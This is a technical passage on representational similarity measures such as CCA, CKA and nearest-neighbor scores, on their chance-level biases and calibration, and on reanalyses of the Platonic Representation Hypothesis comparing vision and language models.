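| 9 | 1 × 1 × 64 | 64 | 0.001 | 0.006 |

The first two layers have more features than there are test images, so if they have full rank, the theorem implies that their CCA score against every layer is 1. All the other layers would then match layer 1 or layer 2.

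But Kornblith and colleagues used the 50,000 training images, and no layer has that many features, so the theorem doesn't explain the failure by itself. In a related comparison, they chose the training set specifically to help the CCA methods, which are sensitive to the number of examples.

### Why CCA may have failed below the threshold

Unequal chance levels are a likely cause. This is an inference from the formulas, since Kornblith and colleagues don't report scores for shuffled images.

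For the last layer in the table, which has 64 features, the chance level of mean squared CCA is 0.001 against the correct match and 0.33 against either of the first two layers. The true similarity would have to be much higher at the correct match to offset this difference. Layers 3 to 8 have the same problem to a lesser degree. If the matches depended only on these chance levels, all seven later layers would match one of the first two, and at most two of nine matches, or 22%, could be correct. The actual accuracy was 10.6%.

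The mean correlation did even worse, at 1.4%. Random guessing would rarely do that badly, so something must have biased the matching against the correct layers. Differences in chance levels could explain this bias, because the mean correlation of two unrelated layers is lowest when they have the same width.

Between layer 1 and an unrelated layer of 64 features, the squared correlations are all close to 0.33, so the correlations are all close to 0.57. Between layer 1 and an unrelated layer of the same width, the squared correlations still average 0.33 but vary much more, which lowers the average of their square roots to about 0.50. Layer 6 has a chance level of 0.25 against a layer of its own width, 0.29 against the 64-feature layer and 0.56 against layer 1. In each row, the correct match has the lowest chance level, tied with any other layers of the same width.

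The architecture is another possible cause, besides chance. Layer 9 averages each channel of layer 8 over its 36 positions. If we record layer 8 after its ReLU, each feature of layer 9 is a weighted sum of layer 8's features, so the column space of layer 9 lies inside that of layer 8. Any layer with 64 features therefore overlaps at least as much with layer 8 as with layer 9. Even with unlimited images, CCA can't give layer 9's correct match a higher score than layer 8.

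This problem affects regression less because Kornblith and colleagues added the scores from both directions. Layer 8 predicts the other network's layer 9 at least as well as layer 9's true counterpart does, but layer 9 has only 64 features and may predict layer 8 poorly, so the sum of the two scores can still favor the correct match. Regression also gives more weight to high-variance features, which separately trained networks tend to share.

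Differences in chance level were much smaller for linear CKA. A participation ratio can't exceed the number of features, so the chance level between layers 1 and 9 is at most √(16,384 × 64)/49,999, or about 0.02, compared with 0.33 for mean squared CCA. The chance level for linear CKA would be even lower if the variance were concentrated in a few directions.

The 99.3% accuracy applies to layers compared on 50,000 images. With a participation ratio of 30 in both layers, the chance level is 0.0006 for 50,000 images but 0.15 for 200. The test also checks only which score is highest. Adding 0.5 to every score wouldn't change the result, so a good result doesn't mean that the scores themselves are accurate.

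Kornblith and colleagues also compared one of these small networks with a 14-layer ResNet. No layer has a known counterpart in this case, so they could only judge by eye whether later layers in one network matched later layers in the other. Only CKA showed a meaningful correspondence.

### Layers of equal width

The results were very different for transformers, the design behind most current language models. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten transformers to translate English into German and compared their encoders, the parts that process the English text. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, which alternate between self-attention, which combines information across tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Random guessing would match a sublayer to its counterpart in another encoder 8% of the time.

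They recorded activations for 75,804 tokens at four points in each sublayer: after normalizing them, after multiplying each feature by a learned constant, after the attention or feed-forward operation, and after adding the sublayer's input back to its output.

| Index | After normalizing | After scaling | After the main operation | After the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
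| PWCCA | 88.5% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear regression | 78.1% | 83.7% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |

Every index did far better than guessing, and mean squared CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. All the sublayers have the same width, so if they have full rank, the chance level of mean squared CCA is the same in every cell. This chance level can raise all the scores in a row without changing which is highest.

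This fits the idea that unequal chance levels caused CCA's failure on the convolutional networks, but doesn't prove it, because the two tests also differ in the type of network, the data and the number of examples per feature. A more direct test would repeat the first experiment after projecting every layer onto 64 random directions. Mean squared CCA would then have a chance level of 0.0013 in every cell. If the accuracy rose sharply, unequal widths would probably be the cause of the failure, though the projection would also discard real information from the wide layers.

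Scaling the features can't change mean squared CCA, but the table shows that it raised the accuracy of linear CKA from 78.6% to 95.6%. After scaling, linear CKA also showed that attention sublayers resembled other attention sublayers more than feed-forward ones, a pattern that CCA couldn't detect. CCA was still better at most points, so these results don't show that CKA is generally better for matching layers.

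### One brain region and many layers

Neuroscientists often compare a brain region with each layer of an image network to find which layer resembles it most. The results form a heatmap with a single row. Murphy and colleagues did this with ResNet18 and with CORnet-S, an image network whose four blocks correspond to areas of the visual system. They averaged results over three people for each type of brain recording. In the shuffled condition, they also averaged over five random shuffles for each person.

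Uncorrected CKA with the primary visual cortex rose across the layers of both networks, even for shuffled recordings. The number of images and the brain region's participation ratio are the same for every layer, so the average score over many shuffles can change only if the network layers' participation ratio changes. If the average score doubles from one layer to another, the second layer's participation ratio must be four times as high.

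Layer width doesn't explain the rise. ResNet18's flattened layers become narrower with depth, so a formula based on width alone would give scores that stay level or fall slightly.

Debiased CKA removed the rise. With the images in their original order, early visual regions in the functional MRI data were most similar to early layers, and later regions to later layers, as earlier studies had reported. The correction therefore reversed which end of the network looked more similar to the primary visual cortex.

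Debiased CKA is too low when a recording captures only part of a neural population, as we saw in the last section. This matters less for choosing the layer that best matches a brain region. If we record the network's layers completely, the error depends only on the region, so it lowers all of that region's scores by about the same factor. The best match stays the same, but comparisons between regions can still be misleading.

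Murphy and colleagues also varied the share of images they shuffled, from 0% to 100%, and compared two brain regions with the first three layers of ResNet18. In the primary visual cortex, which had a positive debiased score, similarity fell gradually as they shuffled more images. In a left-hemisphere region that responds to scenes, debiased CKA was near zero before any shuffling, and shuffling changed neither the debiased nor the uncorrected score. The uncorrected score was therefore already at its chance level.

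When a researcher instead compares one layer with several brain measurements, the length of a recording can matter as much as the size of a brain region. For magnetoencephalography, Murphy and colleagues used 39 sensors and 200 time steps per second, so a single time step has 39 features and half a second has 3,900. If the recordings were isotropic noise on 1,854 images, using the longer window would increase uncorrected CKA with any given layer almost sixfold. A longer window could therefore seem to capture more of what the network represents even if it only adds noise.

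### Blocks of nearly identical layers

Some patterns in heatmaps remain after the correction for chance but are still misleading. Nguyen and colleagues compared the layers within individual ResNets of different widths and depths. In large networks, they found a block structure, a long run of consecutive layers that were all highly similar. Smaller networks also developed it when trained on fewer images, so it depends on the size of the network relative to its training data.

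To save memory, Nguyen and colleagues processed the test images in batches of 256. With so few examples, two unrelated layers of 16,384 isotropic features would have an uncorrected CKA of 0.98. The researchers used the debiased HSIC estimate instead, averaging it over all the batches before calculating CKA. They prove that, with enough passes through the data, this average approaches the HSIC value for the whole dataset. Chance similarity between wide layers therefore does not explain the blocks.

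The blocks of similar layers come from a single principal component. In the layers of a block, the first component accounts for most of the variance and is nearly the same in every layer. Linear CKA weights each pair of components by the product of their variances, so the score for two of these layers is close to the squared cosine of the angle between their first components. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from every layer, the blocks almost disappeared.

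*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) later found that a small number of images can make one component dominate. Most images had small values on the first component, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images looked alike. They had blue backgrounds for one network and white backgrounds for another of the same design trained from a different random start.

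Dominant images also produced unusually large activations in the block's layers. Solid blue images produced even larger activations in the network whose dominant images were blue, but solid white images did not. The reverse was true in the other network. So the blocks reflect a real but simple property of the images, and that property varies from one training run to the next.

A simplified case shows how strongly a few images can affect the heatmap. Suppose a layer places 100 out of 10,000 images far from the rest, all in the same direction, and keeps the others close together. Any two layers that separate the same 100 images have a CKA near 1, however differently they arrange the other 9,900. If two networks separate sets of 100 with no images in common, their CKA is about 0.0001, and if the sets share 50 images, it is about 0.24. This matches the first study by Nguyen and colleagues, in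 which layers in a block were nearly identical within one network but very different between networks.

Layer matching therefore fails on blocks in two ways. Within a network, all the scores in a block are close to 1, so the differences between them are weak evidence of which layers are most alike. Between networks, a layer in a block may not resemble any layer of the other network, even if both networks have the same design and similar accuracy.

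A CKA near 1 can be far above chance and still mostly describe how the layers treat a few images. A heatmap of chance levels does not show this. If the first component has 90% of the variance, for example, the participation ratio is at most 1.23, and the chance level for 10,000 images is about 0.0001.

The most direct check is to remove the dominant images and draw the heatmap again. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of images with the largest values on the first component, the blocks disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one of them, removing 1% was enough.

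Randomly altering the colors of the training images also reduced blocks. Penalizing any layer whose first principal component explained more than 20% of the variance during training eliminated them without lowering accuracy.

The layers in a block may be redundant, and there is some independent evidence for this. In their first study, Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer. The classifiers' accuracy hardly improved from one layer to the next inside a block, and removing some of these layers had little effect on the network's test accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a convolutional network with eight times the usual depth. More than half of its layers were very similar to the last one, and classifiers trained on its layers stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

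These tests use accuracy on all images, so they are much better evidence of redundancy than the heatmap, which a few images with blue backgrounds can dominate.

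## Best-layer scores across models of different width and depth

A heatmap has a score for every pair of layers, but comparing many models requires one number per pair of models. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers correspond, so they often report the highest score in the heatmap, called the best-layer score. Gröger and colleagues show that this practice gives deep models higher scores, because the maximum tends to rise by chance as the number of layer pairs grows.

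### Why the maximum rises with depth

Pairing every layer of one model with every layer of another gives 4 pairs if each model has 2 layers and 16,384 if each has 128. The table shows the best-layer score we would expect from unrelated models if chance scores were independent and normally distributed. The scores use debiased CKA, which averages zero for unrelated layers of any width.

| Layers per model | Pairs searched | Highest score, in standard deviations | With 50 examples | With 1,024 examples |
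|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 64 | 2.3 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 3.2 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 4.0 | 0.12 | 0.005 |

Debiasing each score therefore doesn't debias their maximum. The effect is large with 50 examples and small with 1,024.

Gröger and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require the scores to be independent. Suppose the chance scores of all M pairs have the same average μ, and the probability that any one of them exceeds μ by t or more is at most exp(−t²/2σ²). The probability that at least one of them does so is then at most M times as large. This limit stays above 1, and so excludes nothing, until t reaches σ√(2 log M). Beyond that point it falls quickly, and adding up what remains gives

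$$
\mathbb{E}\left[T_{\max}\right]\le\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\log M}
$$

where T_max is the best-layer score and M is at least 2. The square root and the logarithm make the growth slow. Going from 4 pairs to 16,384 multiplies √log M by only 2.6.

Real models may stay well below this upper bound. Neighboring layers usually have similar activations, so searching both adds less than searching two unrelated layers. If all the layers of a model were identical, searching more than one would add nothing.

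To test the effect, Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of models with 2 to 128 layers, each layer made of independent Gaussian noise with eight features per example. The highest linear CKA rose with the number of layers. But at eight features per example, every pair of layers has a chance level of 8/9, or 0.89, and chance scores vary very little around it. With 1,024 examples, our earlier formulas imply that going from 2 to 128 layers would add less than 0.001 to the highest score, so nearly all of the false similarity in this setting comes from width.

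Depth can matter more in real networks, because their layers have unequal chance levels. In the example with three layers per network, the chance level of linear CKA ranged from 0.05 to 0.60. If those networks were unrelated, their best-layer score would be about 0.60, because the maximum would almost always come from the last pair. A deeper model is more likely to include a layer with a high participation ratio, and one such layer is enough to raise the maximum.

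### Calibrating the maximum

The solution is to compare the observed maximum with other maxima. Gröger and colleagues extend the permutation baseline for one pair of layers to the whole search:

1. Compute the score of every pair of layers and record the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the examples in the second model, using the same new order for all its layers. Recompute every score and record the highest, whichever pair it comes from.
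3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times, and find the critical value τ from T and the shuffled maxima, as for a single pair.
4. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative.

When the summary is a maximum, this is the "maxT" procedure that Westfall and Young published in 1993. It also works for other summaries, such as the average of the five highest scores, as long as step 2 computes the same summary.

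Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work, because some pairs exceed their own 5% thresholds by chance. With 10 layers per model and independent pairs, at least one of the 100 pairs would exceed its threshold 99% of the time, so the best calibrated score would almost always be positive. In the simulation, the maximum of separately calibrated scores still rose with the number of layers, while the maximum stayed level when it was itself calibrated.

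The difference can be large for a single comparison. Suppose the best-layer score is 0.30 and the winning pair's own threshold is 0.20. Its separately calibrated score is 0.10/0.80, or about 0.13. If 5% of the shuffled maxima exceed 0.28, the calibrated maximum is 0.02/0.72, or about 0.03.

Step 2 uses the same shuffle for all layers because separate shuffles would make a hundred nearly identical layer pairs behave like a hundred independent ones. The shuffled maxima would then be too high, and the calibration would hide real similarity.

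Calibrating the maximum of uncorrected CKA can also hide real similarity when chance levels differ across layers. In the three-layer example, suppose the first layers of the two networks had a debiased CKA of 0.50 and all other layers were unrelated. The uncorrected score of the first layers would be about 0.53, below the chance level of 0.60 for the last layers. The maximum would therefore come from the last layers, and its calibrated value would be close to zero. Calibrating the maximum of the debiased scores instead would reveal the match.

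### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These corrections matter for the much-discussed claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) that large neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and a model that learns enough from either should recover the same world behind them.

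To test this, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with one another and found that the models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than those that did badly. They also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision model an image from Wikipedia and the language model its caption. Language models that predicted text better were more similar to vision models.

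Both tests used mutual nearest neighbors, whose chance level doesn't depend on width. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note in *Back into Plato's Cave* that Huh and colleagues found only a "weak trend of alignment between models" with CKA. Evidence against a trend in CKA therefore doesn't remove the original paper's main evidence, but it is relevant to the broader claim that whole representations converge.

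Chance similarity can especially distort comparisons across model sizes, because larger language models are usually both wider and deeper. With 1,024 examples, a vision layer of 768 isotropic features has a chance CKA of 0.46 with an unrelated language layer of 1,024 features, and 0.62 with one of 8,192. Real activations are less evenly spread, so their chance levels are lower, but wider models could still look more similar to vision models even if they have learned no more about the visual world.

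### What calibration does to the trend

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 captioned images and their 204 pairs of models, which combine 12 language models with 17 vision models. They correlated the pairs' best-layer scores with the language models' ranking on text prediction.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
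| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes row covers only the 48 pairs that include a model from DINOv2, a family of four vision models, because Procrustes takes much longer to calibrate. The other rows cover all 204 pairs.

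Gröger and colleagues conclude from these results that the apparent global convergence came mainly from width and depth, while the convergence of local neighborhoods is real. They propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models come to agree on which inputs are close to each other. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same geometry must also have the same neighborhoods. When they compared language models with video models, calibrated CKA again showed no trend, while nearest-neighbor scores rose with the size of the language model, at least for the larger video models.

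The nearest-neighbor result is the stronger of the two because calibration could hardly have changed it. With 1,024 examples, the chance level is only about 0.01, and searching the layers for the best score raises it by a few thousandths.

The case against global convergence is less clear. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but still above zero, so it doesn't fully support Gröger and colleagues' description of the calibrated CKA scores as showing "no systematic increase". It isn't firm evidence of a trend either, because the 204 pairs reuse the same 12 language models, and with 12 independent points a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. Differences between the vision models also add scatter, which can lower the correlation even if every vision model shows the same trend.

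On the 48 pairs with DINOv2, the RV coefficient, which is the same quantity as linear CKA, fell from 0.92 to 0.31. The calibrated correlation for a single index is therefore 0.45 or 0.31, depending on which vision models are included.

Debiased CKA gives the best evidence that the global trend disappears, but its result is the hardest to explain. Debiasing already removes the effect of width, so calibration should correct only for the search over layers. With 1,024 examples, that search should add about 0.005 to the score if chance scores are roughly normally distributed. An adjustment that small could take the correlation from 0.65 to −0.01 only if the scores differed very little between models. Otherwise, chance scores in real networks must be much more skewed than a normal distribution, which can happen when a few inputs dominate a layer. The correlations alone don't show which explanation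 is right.

A correlation also doesn't measure the level of similarity. Similarity was significantly above chance for all 204 pairs, so the disagreement is only about whether global similarity grows with capability.

### Local against global, or neighbors against distances

Unlike CKA, mutual nearest neighbors uses only nearby inputs and ignores distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the difference Gröger and colleagues attributed to local versus global scale comes mostly from the use of distances.

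To separate the two, they needed a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the examples. To build it, go through all pairs of examples from the closest to the most distant, and link a pair only if no chain of existing links already connects it. The result has n − 1 links. The score is the fraction of links that appear in both models' trees:

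$$
S(X,Y)=\frac{\lvert T_X\cap T_Y\rvert}{n-1}
$$

Here T_X and T_Y are the two sets of links. The score's chance level doesn't depend on width. Shuffling makes each link in one tree equally likely to connect any of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of examples, so the average score is 2/n, or 0.002 for 1,024 examples.

You et al. used the same 204 pairs of models, the same number of examples and the same calibrated maximum. The tree score and the nearest-neighbor score both generally rose with model size, and their rank correlation across the pairs was 0.968.

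They then made both scores require similar distances. First they divided all distances in a layer by that layer's 90th percentile, to put the two models on the same scale. Then they counted each shared neighbor or link with a weight of

$$
w=\exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log d_X-\log d_Y\rvert}{h}\right)
$$

where d_X and d_Y are the rescaled distances and h is the tolerance. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at h = 1, 0.39 at h = 0.1 and almost zero at h = 0.01. The table shows how much of the original calibrated score remained on average.

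| Tolerance h | Nearest neighbors | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, because every mismatch in distance now lowers them. More importantly, the trend with model size also flattened for both measures, and their scores fell at nearly the same rate. The measures diverged only at the strictest settings. At h = 0.0001, 89.7% of the pairs were still significant for nearest neighbors, but only 40.2% for the spanning tree.

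This is good evidence that agreement on distances is weaker than agreement on neighbors. It is a better test than that of Gröger and colleagues, who used CKA with a Gaussian kernel so narrow that the score hardly depends on the data.

The evidence for global convergence is weaker, because a minimum spanning tree partly reflects local structure. When no two distances are equal, the tree always links each example to its nearest neighbor. These links make up more than half of the tree, since each one can join at most two examples to their nearest neighbors. A high correlation with the nearest-neighbor score is therefore unsurprising. The remaining links connect separate groups, and scoring only those would test more directly whether models agree on the overall arrangement. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

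### Comparisons with a million examples

Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is about 1% of the dataset, so the neighborhood is not very local. If the dataset contains only a few cars, a car's nearest neighbors may be other vehicles in both models because nothing closer is available. With a million images, the nearest neighbors in a vision model might be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in a language model might be captions about the same make of car.

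Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as queries but searching for their neighbors in larger datasets of up to 15 million image–text pairs. They compared DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA.

| Neighbors compared | 1,024 examples | 15 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

When they let k grow with the dataset, at 1% of the examples, the score stayed about the same.

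The scores at 15 million examples are still far above chance, because the chance level fell even faster. A harder test alone does not explain the drop, because two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes shared their single nearest neighbor about 60% of the time at every dataset size up to a million, and two DINOv2 models did so 35% to 45% of the time. Vision and language models therefore mostly disagree on fine distinctions that models of the same kind agree on.

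Layer selection doesn't explain the drop either. Koepke and colleagues first chose the best pair of layers on the 1,024 examples and kept it for the larger datasets, which could have favored the small dataset. When they chose the layers again at each size and subtracted the average score of shuffled pairs, the scores still fell. Longer captions, about 500 words per image, raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the dataset grew.

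The trend with language-model capability also depends on k. With a million examples, it disappeared at k = 10 but returned when k was 1% of the dataset. The local convergence that remained after calibration is therefore agreement about broad categories, and the results from 1,024 examples can't support a claim about fine detail.

Koepke and colleagues also found considerable global similarity. On ImageNet photographs with detailed captions, calibrated CKA between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of its value between two vision models. For RSA, which ranks all the distances, the figure was only 51% to 58%. CKA's figure was higher because three principal components carried 80% of its weight, and the models agreed best on those three.

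Gröger and colleagues report that CKA shows no trend with capability. These results are compatible with that finding, because a score can be high without rising with capability. They also suggest that the Wikipedia captions lowered the scores in that reanalysis. On the same 1,024 images, CKA between vision and language models rose from 0.66 to 0.82 as Koepke and colleagues replaced short generated captions with longer ones. The original captions were even less informative than the short generated ones.

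Huh and colleagues had warned that different senses can capture different information, which may prevent models from converging completely. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its color. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of Huh's coauthors, for discussing their disagreements. Isola and Brian Cheung, another of Huh's coauthors, have since adopted debiased CKA in their work with Wang.

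Koepke and colleagues tested the hypothesis separately with more recent language models. They evaluated 55 language models on the original 1,024 examples and checked whether those stronger than the 2024 study's models continued its trend. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by commonsense completion or text prediction. When they used tests of reasoning and knowledge, similarity to DINOv2 leveled off, and the old trend line predicted the new scores less well than the average of those scores did. They used the same vision models throughout, so the leveling off may partly reflect those models' limits. They leave open what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.
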